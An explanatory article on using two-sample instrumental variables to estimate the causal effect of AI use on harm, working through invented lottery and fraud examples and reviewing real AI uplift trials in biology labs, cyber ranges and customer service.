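# Estimating the Effect of AI Assistance on Harm with Two-Sample Instrumental Variables

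## AI uplift, and how an instrument isolates a causal effect

Two-sample instrumental variables is a statistical method for estimating how a treatment affects an outcome when no single dataset records both for the same people. It combines two datasets that both contain an instrument, a variable that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

The method addresses a gap in research on the risks of AI. Researchers can give a random half of their participants access to an AI system and measure how well everyone then does at a task such as breaking into a practice network. But police, banks and insurers hold the records of actual frauds and intrusions, and those records cover other people. How an instrument works is easiest to understand when a single dataset includes who had access, who used the AI, and what happened afterwards.

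### What uplift means

Uplift is how much AI changes what people can do, or the harm they cause, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Not everyone uses the word this way, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the competing usages. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI institute associates the term with bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. The AI company Anthropic similarly focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but does not define the method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next rather than for a change in what people can do.

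The guidelines drop "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes that AI helps. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials. They keep the word but call it a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift is not well defined and is therefore hard to measure.

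Uplift is hard to measure partly because "the tools they would otherwise have" could mean a search engine or last year's chatbot. The same model could show large uplift compared with a library and almost none compared with rival models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, takes other public models into account when assessing a release, on the reasoning that the added risk is probably low if those models are about as capable and have few safeguards.

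Even once the comparison is settled, "uplift" can refer to three different effects, which we can distinguish with some notation. Z is assignment, meaning whether a person was given, or happened to get, access to the AI system. X is AI use, meaning whether the person actually did the task with AI. Y is harm, such as a completed fraud or intrusion, rather than a score on a test task.

Uplift trials estimate how access to AI affects task performance. For example, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tests how AI access affects lower-skilled attackers' performance on cybersecurity challenges. UK AISI uses the same design to measure productivity in ordinary work tasks.

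The effect of access on harm is the difference that access makes to the damage people do, averaged over everyone with access, including those who never open the program. Trial statisticians call this kind of average an intention-to-treat effect, and researchers who use instrumental variables call it the reduced form.

The effect of AI use on harm is the change that results when a person who would have worked without AI works with it. Paskov and colleagues define uplift studies by "access to or use of" AI systems, which doesn't separate the effect of access from the effect of use. The distinction matters little when nearly everyone uses the tool, but the two effects can differ by a factor of two when half the people ignore it. A large effect on task performance doesn't guarantee that either access or use affects harm, because a person may learn to build a convincing phishing page and never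 publish one.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

A simple comparison of the harm caused by people who used AI and people who did not can mislead, because people choose whether to use AI. Someone already intent on fraud has more reason than most to use a tool that helps, and such people would have caused more harm than others even without AI. The comparison counts that extra harm as part of AI's effect.

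An invented example shows how misleading a comparison of AI users with non-users can be. Suppose assignment raises AI use from 10% to 60% and raises harm from 4 to 5 per 1,000 people. Among the unassigned, the 10% who use AI anyway, perhaps through a friend's account, cause harm at a rate of 13 per 1,000, and the other 90% at a rate of 3 per 1,000, which averages to 4 per 1,000. An analyst who compares these two groups would conclude that AI adds 10 harms per 1,000 users, but the true effect is 2 per 1,000 among the people for whom these data can reveal it.

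*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes the same point about workplaces, where AI use and performance may rise together because keener staff took up the tool or because management reorganised in the same month. Analysts can adjust for recorded traits, but a dataset that includes age and occupation is unlikely to include criminal intent.

### What makes a variable an instrument

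Researchers can't randomly assign people to commit crimes with or without AI, but they can more easily randomise access to AI, for example by lottery in a trial. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis*, describe an instrument as something that shifts the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome, and can affect the outcome only through the treatment.

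Relevance means that assignment changes AI use, which anyone with the data can check. In the invented example, assignment raises AI use from 10% to 60%, so relevance holds.

Independence means that assignment is unrelated to the hidden causes of harm or of AI use. A lottery ensures this, but a waiting list does not if the people most eager to misuse the system sign up first.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects harm only through AI use. A lottery does not guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist (1994) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, the economics paper behind most modern work of this kind. Their example is the Vietnam draft lottery, which can be used to estimate the effect of military service on earnings because it made some men more likely to serve. Although the draft numbers were random, the instrument fails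 if a man's number affected his earnings by some route other than service. No test on the data can confirm the assumption, and Imbens and Angrist say that analysts have to consider it case by case.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) shows that the exclusion restriction is a substantive assumption mainly for people whose treatment does not depend on their assignment. Let Y(z, x) be the harm a person would cause under assignment z and AI use x. For people who never use AI, the restriction requires Y(0, 0) = Y(1, 0), meaning that access they don't use has no effect on the harm they cause. For people who always use it, the restriction requires Y(0, 1) = Y(1, 1). For those whose use follows their assignment, the assumption is mostly a matter of interpretation, with the analyst attributing any effect of assignment to AI use.

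A small violation can cause a larger error in the estimate, because the estimator will divide the change in harm by the change in AI use. Suppose that in the invented example everyone with access also gets a briefing on how fraud works, and that the briefing alone adds 0.5 harms per 1,000 people. Half of the observed rise in harm then does not come from AI use. Since the change in AI use is 0.5, the briefing adds 1 harm per 1,000 to the estimated effect. The bias would be larger if assignment changed use less.

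### Four types of people

The three conditions are still not enough, because people can respond to assignment in opposite ways. Each person has two potential choices: X(0) is whether they would use AI if not assigned, and X(1) is whether they would if assigned. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025), a review of instrumental variable methods in genetics, divides people into the standard four compliance types. The last column below shows how the invented population divides among these types, assuming it has no defiers.

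| Type | Uses AI if not assigned | Uses AI if assigned | Share (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | yes | yes | 10% |
| Complier | no | yes | 50% |
| Never-taker | no | no | 40% |
| Defier | yes | no | 0% |

The two rates of use determine each type's share. Unassigned people who use AI must be always-takers, so always-takers make up 10%. Assigned people who do not use it must be never-takers, so never-takers make up 40%. Compliers are the remaining 50%. An individual's type is usually unknown because nobody observes the same person both with and without assignment. For example, an assigned person who uses AI could be a complier or an always-taker.

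The assumption that there are no defiers is called monotonicity. Imbens and Angrist show that without it, AI use could raise harm in every person and assignment could still appear to do nothing, because the extra harm among people whom assignment moves into AI use could offset the harm avoided among people whom it moves out. They also give an example where the assumption probably fails. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people overall. Monotonicity requires the lenient official to accept everyone the strict one would have accepted, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. The same doubt would apply to two reviewers vetting applications for access to an AI system.

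Monotonicity holds by design when people who are not assigned the treatment cannot get it, as *Profiling Compliers in Instrumental Variables Designs* (2021) notes. It is not guaranteed in the invented population, where a tenth of the unassigned use AI anyway. A defier there might be someone who would have used an anonymous account but avoids AI altogether after receiving an official account that logs every request. Chen and colleagues class monotonicity among assumptions that data cannot directly verify, because it concerns what each person would choose with and without assignment, and each person makes only one of those choices.

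### The ratio, step by step

Under these assumptions, we can derive the effect of AI use on harm from two observable differences. The derivation is short and follows Imbens and Angrist's proof in slightly different notation.

Under the exclusion restriction, a person's harm depends on AI use alone, so each person has just two potential outcomes: Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without. Let τ be the difference Y(1) − Y(0), the effect of AI use on that person. Observed harm is then Y(0), plus τ if the person uses AI:

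Y = Y(0) + X · τ

Now take averages, written E. Among assigned people, X equals X(1). Independence means that assigned people resemble everyone else in their potential outcomes and choices, so their average stands for the whole population:

E(Y | Z = 1) = E( Y(0) + X(1) · τ )

The same reasoning applies to unassigned people:

E(Y | Z = 0) = E( Y(0) + X(0) · τ )

Subtracting the second line from the first removes Y(0), and with it every pre-existing difference in people's inclination to cause harm. What remains is the reduced form:

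Reduced form = E( (X(1) − X(0)) · τ )

The factor X(1) − X(0) is 0 for always-takers and never-takers, whose behaviour assignment does not change. It is 1 for compliers and −1 for defiers. The reduced form is therefore the share of compliers times their average effect, minus the share of defiers times theirs. Monotonicity deletes the defiers:

Reduced form = share of compliers × average τ among compliers

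The first stage, which is the effect of assignment on AI use, comes out even more simply. It is the average of X(1) − X(0), and without defiers that is just the share of compliers. Relevance ensures that it is not zero, so division is safe:

Reduced form ÷ first stage = average τ among compliers

That average is the complier effect, which economists also call the local average treatment effect.

In the invented example, the first stage is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.5, and the reduced form is 5 − 4 = 1 per 1,000. The complier effect is the reduced form divided by the first stage, or 2 per 1,000. Assigning 1,000 people produces 500 extra AI users and one extra harm, which is a rate of 2 extra harms per 1,000 extra users.

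The invented rates from earlier illustrate this. Always-takers cause harm at a rate of 13 per 1,000 whether assigned or not, and never-takers at a rate of 3. The compliers' rate rises from 3 without AI to 5 with it. Weighting these rates by the shares of the three types gives 4 per 1,000 without assignment and 5 with it, and the whole difference comes from compliers. The always-takers' high rate, which distorted the naive comparison, contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels out.

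The complier effect also leaves out always-takers. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* explains that the effect on always-takers can't be estimated without further assumptions, because nobody observes what they do without the treatment. In the example, they might cause 13 harms per 1,000 without AI, or only 1. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes compliers as "those who actually used the AI system", which is right only if the control group has no other way to get it. Here, one in six assigned users is an always-taker, not a complier.

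Who complies also depends on how the treatment is offered. Chen and colleagues study a cancer-screening trial in which one site simplified its consent procedure. Among matched participants offered screening, uptake was 52% for those who enrolled before the change and 79% for those who enrolled after it, with no uptake in the control groups. Many of the later compliers would not have been screened under the earlier procedure. A more generous offer of AI access would likewise change the complier effect if the additional users use AI differently.

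If monotonicity fails, the ratio becomes a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers, as *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (2021) describes. In a variant of the invented example, 5% of people are defiers and 55% are compliers, which leaves the rates of AI use unchanged. If AI use affects both types equally, the ratio is still correct. If it adds 10 harms per 1,000 among defiers, the true complier effect is about 2.7 per 1,000, but the ratio still gives 2. A few defiers bias the ratio only slightly unless AI affects them very differently from compliers, which may be true of people who avoid a monitored account.

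The first stage needs only data on assignment and AI use, and the reduced form needs only data on assignment and harm, so the two can come from separate datasets.

### Access as an instrument at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used access to AI as an instrument for AI use in a real workplace. The outcome was customer service rather than harm, but the structure is the same, and one company held all the records.

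The experiment took place at Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, where agents answer customers' questions about refunds, exchanges and deliveries by text chat. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an AI assistant for four weeks, from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a possible solution, which agents could send unchanged, edit or ignore. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used the assistant.

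Agents in the bottom fifth by earlier customer ratings used the assistant's suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for agents in the top fifth. Comparing heavy users with light users would therefore have meant comparing weaker agents with stronger ones, which would have made the assistant look worse than it was. The bias runs in the same direction in the invented example, where the people who used AI were more harmful to begin with and the difference was attributed to AI.

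The researchers measured use as the share of an agent's chats on a given day in which the agent sent an AI suggestion, edited or not. They compared changes over time between the two groups, using the four weeks before the trial as a baseline. Access raised use by 0.254, or about 25 percentage points. It lowered the logarithm of the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 0.082, a cut of 7.9%. Dividing −0.082 by 0.254 gives −0.323, their estimate of the effect of use itself. By that estimate, going from using AI in no chats to using it in all of them would cut the time by 27.6%. Access raised customer ratings, on a scale of one to five, by 0.042 points, and use raised them by 0.184. Neither had any detectable effect on whether customers came back within three days with the same problem.

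Because use here is a share rather than a yes or no, the estimate is an effect per unit of added use, not exactly the complier effect derived above. The average also combines opposite effects. Full use of the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 2.1 points among agents in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 1.5 points among those in the top fifth. An average complier effect of AI use on harm could likewise combine people whom AI makes more dangerous with people whom it makes less dangerous.

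Relevance, independence and monotonicity are easy to defend in this experiment, since Alibaba randomised access and agents without it could not use the assistant. Ni and colleagues worry about exclusion, because access might change how agents work even when they send no suggestion. For example, an agent who reads the suggested diagnosis and then types a reply from scratch counts as a non-user, even though the AI has helped. They respond that the suggestions appeared in a separate box and did not change the ordinary workflow. They also ran a placebo test on agents who had access but never used the assistant. These agents should show no effect if access affects outcomes only through use.

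They found no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes and took this as support for the exclusion restriction. The result is reassuring for speed, where the estimate for never-takers is 0.010, compared with −0.082 for everyone with access. It is much less reassuring for ratings, where the never-takers' estimate is 0.039 points (standard error 0.030), almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone with access. The comparison is rough, since the placebo regression seems to use single chats while the main one uses daily averages, and agents who never use the assistant are a self-selected group. Still, plausible values for the never-takers' ratings effect range from about −0.02 to 0.10, which is consistent with either no direct effect or one large enough to account for the entire gain in ratings.

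## How two files are combined into one estimate

Alibaba could link access, use and results for each agent. The two-sample design is for cases where nobody can make that link, as with most fraud or intrusion. It uses two files: a treatment sample, which records assignment and AI use, and an outcome sample, which records assignment and harm.

Suppose the invented example involves a lottery for free access to an AI system, which one entrant in ten wins. The company surveys 2,000 entrants about their AI use, deliberately choosing 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers. The police have a separate file on a million other entrants, which records who won and who committed fraud.

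| File (invented) | Lottery result | People | AI users | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment sample (survey) | won | 1,000 | 600 | unknown |
| Treatment sample (survey) | lost | 1,000 | 100 | unknown |
| Outcome sample (police) | won | 100,000 | unknown | 500 |
| Outcome sample (police) | lost | 900,000 | unknown | 3,600 |

The first stage comes from the survey, in which 60% of winners and 10% of losers use AI, a difference of 0.5. The reduced form comes from the police file, which records 5 frauds per 1,000 winners and 4 per 1,000 losers, a difference of 1 per 1,000. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives 2 per 1,000, the same complier effect as before, even though nobody knows whether any particular fraudster used AI. The division is valid only if winning raises AI use by as much among the people in the police file as among those in the survey. That condition holds here,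 apart from chance differences, because both files draw on the same lottery.

### From household surveys to genetics

The idea goes back at least to Klevmarken's *Missing Variables and Two-stage Least-Squares Estimation from More than One Data Set* (1982). Klevmarken observed that large surveys were expensive, that worries about privacy made households less willing to take part, and that privacy rules could stop researchers from linking one person's answers across surveys. Someone studying how households spend both their money and their time would need a budget survey and a time-use survey, because no survey at the time covered both. But both kinds recorded income and other household characteristics, which a researcher could use to predict in one survey what only the other had measured.

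Economists took up the method after Angrist and Krueger applied a version of it to American schools in *The Effect of Age at School Entry on Educational Attainment* (1990). Most later work dates the paper to 1992, when a journal published it. American laws typically made children stay in school until a specified birthday. A child who started school older would have completed fewer grades by that birthday and could leave with less education.

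No large dataset recorded both the age at which people started school and the education they eventually completed. Angrist and Krueger derived starting ages from the 1960 census, taken when the generation they studied were still children, and took the same generation's completed education from the 1980 census. Both censuses recorded quarter of birth, which served as the instrument because children born early in the year tended to start school older. According to *How does the age of school entry impact schooling?*, Benevit's summary of the study, the samples were men born between 1946 and 1952. Those who started older completed less schooling, and Angrist and Krueger concluded that compulsory schooling laws were keeping roughly 10% of students in school.

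In *School Entry, Educational Attainment and Quarter of Birth*, Barua and Lang (2009) reworked the study with the same two censuses for people born between 1949 and 1953. Among 96,676 people in the 1960 census, being born in the first quarter of the year raised school starting age by 0.2447 years. Among 373,845 people in the 1980 census, it lowered completed schooling by 0.0444 years. Dividing −0.0444 by 0.2447 gives an estimate of −0.18, meaning that starting school a year older reduces completed schooling by about a fifth of a year.

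Barua and Lang think this figure is a poor guide to what happens when a state raises its entry age. Parents often hold back children born late in the year, so a late birthday makes some children start younger and others start older, which violates monotonicity. They tried another instrument, whether state law required a child to wait, while controlling for quarter of birth. The estimate fell to −0.008, with a standard error of 0.073. Their simulations suggest that the two results differ mainly because the instruments affect when different children start school, and that violating monotonicity distorts the quarter-of-birth estimate only modestly. Combining two files doesn't fix either problem, which would arise just as easily in a single complete file.

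Angrist's 1990 study of the Vietnam draft lottery, which Angrist and Pischke describe in their econometrics textbook, is an even closer parallel to AI and crime. The US Social Security Administration had records of men's earnings but not of their military service, while military records showed who had served. Neither set of records needed to include draft lottery numbers, because the numbers depended on date of birth, which both included. An instrument can therefore link two files even if neither contains it, as long as both contain whatever determines it.

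Genetic epidemiologists now use the method widely. Their instruments are gene variants, which people inherit in a way that resembles a lottery. To estimate whether body weight affects heart disease, for example, they can combine one study of genes and weight with another of genes and heart disease. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) note in *Two-Sample Instrumental Variable Analyses using Heterogeneous Samples* that it is often easier to find two large studies like these than one that measured genes, the suspected cause and the disease in the same people. Researchers often have only the published summary of each study, not the data on individuals.

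### The calculation, step by step

The standard estimator is two-sample two-stage least squares. In the simplest case, with one instrument and no other variables, it works like this:

1. In the treatment sample, regress AI use on assignment. This fits a line, X = a + b · Z, whose slope b is the estimated first stage.
2. In the outcome sample, use that line to give each person a predicted level of AI use, X̂ = a + b · Z.
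3. Still in the outcome sample, regress harm on X̂. The slope is the estimated effect of AI use on harm.

In the invented example, step 1 gives X = 0.1 + 0.5 · Z. Step 2 assigns a predicted use of 0.6 to every winner in the police file and 0.1 to every loser. Step 3 fits a line through two points, 4 frauds per 1,000 people at a predicted use of 0.1 and 5 per 1,000 at 0.6. Fraud rises by 1 per 1,000 when predicted use rises by 0.5, so the slope is 2 per 1,000.

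This matches the simple division because, with one instrument, the three steps always reduce to a ratio of two slopes. When a regression has a single predictor, its slope is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. Step 3 therefore computes:

Estimate = Cov(X̂, Y) ÷ Var(X̂)

Since X̂ is just a + b · Z, its covariance with harm is b · Cov(Z, Y) and its variance is b² · Var(Z). One b cancels, which leaves:

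Estimate = ( Cov(Z, Y) ÷ Var(Z) ) ÷ b

The expression in parentheses is the reduced form, the slope from regressing harm on assignment in the outcome sample. The slope b comes from the treatment sample. Klevmarken had already pointed out that the estimator takes this form in the simplest case.

Anyone running step 3 in ordinary software should ignore the standard errors it prints, which are usually too small because the software treats the estimate X̂ as a known quantity.

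Many analyses also adjust for traits such as age or place of residence. Klevmarken shows that both files must then include these traits, because omitting one from either file will generally bias the estimate, however large the samples. A single lottery needs no adjustment. But if the company had run a separate lottery in each city, with better odds in some than in others, winners would be concentrated in the cities with better odds. Those cities might have more fraud anyway, so a fair comparison would have to compare people within the same city. The survey and the police file would then both have to record where people live.

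### Why not build one complete file?

Statistical matching is another way to combine the two files. It pairs each person in the police file with a similar person in the survey, copies over the survey answer about AI use, and analyses the result as if it were a single complete file. Klevmarken compared this technique with the two-stage method.

In the invented example, matching people in the police file to random survey respondents would understate the effect of AI use. Suppose an analyst gives each person in the police file the answer of a random respondent with the same lottery result. About 60,000 of the 100,000 winners receive a "yes", as do about 90,000 of the 900,000 losers. Winners commit fraud at a rate of 5 per 1,000 and losers at a rate of 4, whatever answer they are given, so the 150,000 people labeled as AI users commit 300 + 360 = 660 frauds, or 4.4 per 1,000. The remaining 850,000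 people commit 3,440 frauds, or about 4.05 per 1,000. AI use appears to add only 0.35 frauds per 1,000 users, less than a fifth of the complier effect.

The copied answers are correct on average for winners and for losers, but they contain no information about who within each group used AI. Most of the variation in the copied answers is therefore noise, and noise in a predictor pulls its estimated slope towards zero. Two-stage least squares avoids this bias by using only the average for each group. An analyst could also avoid it by using assignment as an instrument in the matched file, but Klevmarken notes that in large samples this is equivalent to the two-stage method, so matching has no advantage.

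### More than two levels of access

Some instruments have several levels. Suppose the invented lottery also had a smaller prize, which was AI access with a daily limit. Of the people who won this prize, 35% use AI and 4.5 per 1,000 commit fraud. There are now three groups, and we get each group's rate of AI use from the survey and its rate of fraud from the police file.

Angrist and Pischke show that with groups like these, two-sample estimation amounts to fitting a line through the group averages. One file gives each group's rate of AI use, plotted horizontally, and the other gives its fraud rate, plotted vertically. In the invented example, the groups with 10%, 35% and 60% AI use have 4, 4.5 and 5 frauds per 1,000 people, respectively. These points lie exactly on a line, and the estimated effect of going from no AI use to full use is 2 more frauds per 1,000 people.

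Real points would scatter around the line, and the estimator would give more weight to the groups measured more precisely. Formal overidentification tests can detect a point that is too far from the line for chance to explain. Such a point could mean, for example, that the smaller prize affects fraud by some route other than AI use, or that the people it persuades to use AI respond differently from those who need the full prize.

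### Dividing covariances instead of slopes

Angrist and Krueger originally proposed a slightly different estimator. With one instrument, it divides the covariance of assignment and harm in the outcome sample by the covariance of assignment and AI use in the treatment sample. Within a single file, this gives the same answer as dividing slopes, because each slope is a covariance divided by the same variance of assignment, which cancels.

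With two files there are two variances, and they cancel only if they are equal. As the samples grow, the covariance version converges to:

True effect × ( Var(Z) in the outcome sample ÷ Var(Z) in the treatment sample )

Zhao and colleagues give this limit. The variance of a yes-or-no instrument is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people assigned. Half of the people in the invented survey won the lottery, so the variance there is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the police file a tenth won, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The ratio is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so as the data grow, the covariance version converges to 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 frauds per 1,000 users instead of 2. If the two shares were swapped, it would converge to about 5.6.

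The error is easy to overlook because winning has the same effect on AI use in both files, which differ only in how many winners they include. The company sensibly over-represented winners in its survey, since a random sample of 2,000 entrants would have contained only about 200.

Inoue and Solon (2005), in *Two-Sample Instrumental Variables Estimators*, point out that survey designers often oversample some groups. The US Current Population Survey oversamples less populous states, and the Health and Retirement Study oversamples Florida residents. Samples can also differ because the populations they come from differ. Zhao and colleagues list a gene variant, rs1421085, whose rarer form has a frequency of 43% in European samples and under 6% in African ones. With a European treatment sample and an African outcome sample, the covariance version would converge to only about a fifth of the true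 effect.

Inoue and Solon show that with one instrument, the two-sample two-stage least squares estimate equals the covariance version multiplied by a correction factor. This factor is the instrument's variance in the treatment sample divided by its variance in the outcome sample. In the invented example, it is 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or about 2.78, which brings the covariance estimate of 0.72 back to 2.

The correction is useful even when both files are random samples from one population. The share of assigned people will differ slightly between them by chance, which adds noise to the covariance version. Two-stage least squares removes that noise, so it is more precise in large samples. According to Inoue and Solon, nearly all the applied researchers who followed Angrist and Krueger were already using two-stage least squares because it is convenient to compute. They may not have realised that it was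 a different estimator.

Zhao and colleagues found that when there are several instruments and their distributions differ between the files, another weighting of the instruments can in theory give a more precise estimate than two-stage least squares. The gain was usually tiny in their simulations, and there is none with a single instrument.

### Working from summary statistics

The estimate in the invented example uses only the eight counts in the table at the start: how many winners and losers are in each file, how many in each survey group used AI, and how many frauds each group in the police file committed. The company and the police could each send a researcher four numbers without having to disclose anything about an individual.

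*Two-Sample IV* (Kasenally, Guan and Windmeijer, 2026) shows that summaries are also sufficient when there are many instruments and control variables. The police would regress harm on the instruments and controls, and the company would regress AI use on the same variables. Each would then report the slopes on the instruments and two matrices showing how uncertain those slopes are, one that assumes the random scatter in the data is equally large for everyone and one that does not. These six summaries are enough to calculate the estimate, its standard error and the usual tests.

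To see why, call the list of reduced-form slopes πy and the list of first-stage slopes πx. The two-stage estimate can then be written as:

Estimate = ( πx′ S πy ) ÷ ( πx′ S πx )

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. S is a matrix that contains measures of how much each instrument varies in the outcome sample and how the instruments vary together. With one instrument, S is a single number that cancels, leaving the familiar ratio πy ÷ πx.

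With several instruments S does not cancel, but the police's regression output contains enough information to replace it, so their individual records aren't needed. The first of the police's two uncertainty matrices equals σ² · S⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the scatter around the regression line. Inverting that matrix gives S ÷ σ². Using this in place of S divides the top and bottom of the fraction by σ², so the estimate doesn't change.

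The standard error can also be calculated without individual records. Because the two files contain different people, chance errors in the company's slopes are unrelated to chance errors in the police's slopes. If the same people were in both files, the errors could be correlated, and measuring that correlation would require linked records. Pacini and Windmeijer (2016), in *Robust inference for the Two-Sample 2SLS estimator*, had already used the independence of these errors to derive standard errors from the two regressions.

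Kasenally and colleagues tested the approach on a 2019 study by Marshall, who had found that education makes Americans less likely to support the Democratic Party. Data on political views and votes came from an election survey covering 2000, 2004 and 2008, and data on education came from the American Community Survey. The instruments were state laws on the minimum school-leaving age, which varied by state and birth cohort. Kasenally and colleagues reproduced Marshall's estimates for all three political outcomes using only the output of the two regressions. The estimate for identifying as a Democrat was −0.143. The standard errors calculated from summaries were slightly smaller than those Marshall had calculated from individual data (0.090 instead of 0.096 for that outcome).

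Zhao and colleagues explain that when an analysis uses several instruments together, published slopes from separate regressions on each instrument are not sufficient without the instruments' covariances. Databases of genetic studies often omit the covariances, so researchers estimate them from outside collections such as the 1000 Genomes Project. The same problem could easily arise with AI. If a company offered free access in some cities, student discounts in others, and both in still others, separate police figures for the free-access cities and the discount cities would mix the effects of the two offers. The police would have to report fraud for each combination of offers, or run one regression that included both offers.

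The company and the police would also have to agree in advance on what counts as assignment and which traits to control for. A researcher who later wanted an estimate for people under 30 would have to ask both to rerun their regressions.

With summary statistics, the company can keep its usage logs private and the police can keep their criminal records private, but the police still have to know who was assigned. In the invented example, someone has to give them the list of lottery winners, which is also personal data. The draft lottery study didn't need such a list because the instrument depended on date of birth, which both agencies already had on file.

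## What AI uplift studies have recorded

A randomised uplift trial is an obvious candidate for the treatment sample because its researchers assign access to AI, and AI systems log what people type. But researchers have differed in how carefully they recorded use, and they measured success at a task instead of harm.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most detailed evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

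The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and because so few people succeeded, the trial had much less statistical power than they intended. They calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

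AI looks more helpful on less demanding measures. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of controls (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction and more than a doubling.

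Records of AI use matter as much as these results for an instrumental variable analysis. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short chunks of text that AI models process. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had used AI to help with the study, but in no more than a quarter of their sessions.

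These figures give a rough first stage. If AI use means using AI at all, and everyone in the AI group used it, the first stage is 100% minus 5.3%, or about 0.95. Dividing the 13.6-point difference in cell-growing success by 0.95 gives a complier effect of 14.3 points, so imperfect compliance hardly changes the estimate.

Only 60% of the AI group ever uploaded an image for the AI to analyse, though this would be a sensible thing to do when a cell culture looks wrong. If use is defined more strictly as uploading images, and no control did so, the first stage falls to 0.6 and the estimated effect rises to about 23 points. But the exclusion restriction then fails, because people who uploaded nothing still typed questions and read the answers. An analyst who wants to borrow this first stage needs a definition of use broad enough to cover every way access could have helped.

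Hong and colleagues also compared heavy and light users within the AI group. Heavy users were not detectably better at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). The researchers take this as evidence against a simple link between how much novices used AI and whether they succeeded. That inference is weak because struggling novices may have asked more questions, just as the weakest agents at Alibaba relied most on their assistant.

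### Trials at a computer

RAND ran its cyber trial for the British government's AI institute between September 2025 and January 2026. It gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to attempt three attack chains, which are sequences of challenges that imitate a complete intrusion. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain were statistically insignificant.

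Novices gained most on the early questions of each chain. RAND interprets this as AI helping them get started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. Refusals make AI use harder to define, because someone who asks for help, gets a refusal and carries on alone has opened the program but received no assistance. Counting that person as a user makes the first stage larger and the estimated effect of use smaller. The choice also determines whether the estimate describes the effect of trying to use AI or the effect of getting help from it.

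*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

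The trial combined two designs. Forty-seven participants with science backgrounds and programming experience were each randomly assigned a task and either AI access or none. The other ten, who had studied subjects such as English or philosophy, worked through many questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but a participant who learns some virology from the AI on one question may use it on the next question without AI.

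AI helped novices far more with answering questions about biology (4.16) than with doing biology by hand (1.42), even though the models were from roughly the same period. Measuring uplift through any single task can therefore be misleading.

### Pilots and system cards

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without finished the procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin for three people with AI and two without.

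Each group had five people, so one person's result changes the group's percentage by 20 points. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt, so the study compared using AI with expert help to using the internet with expert help.

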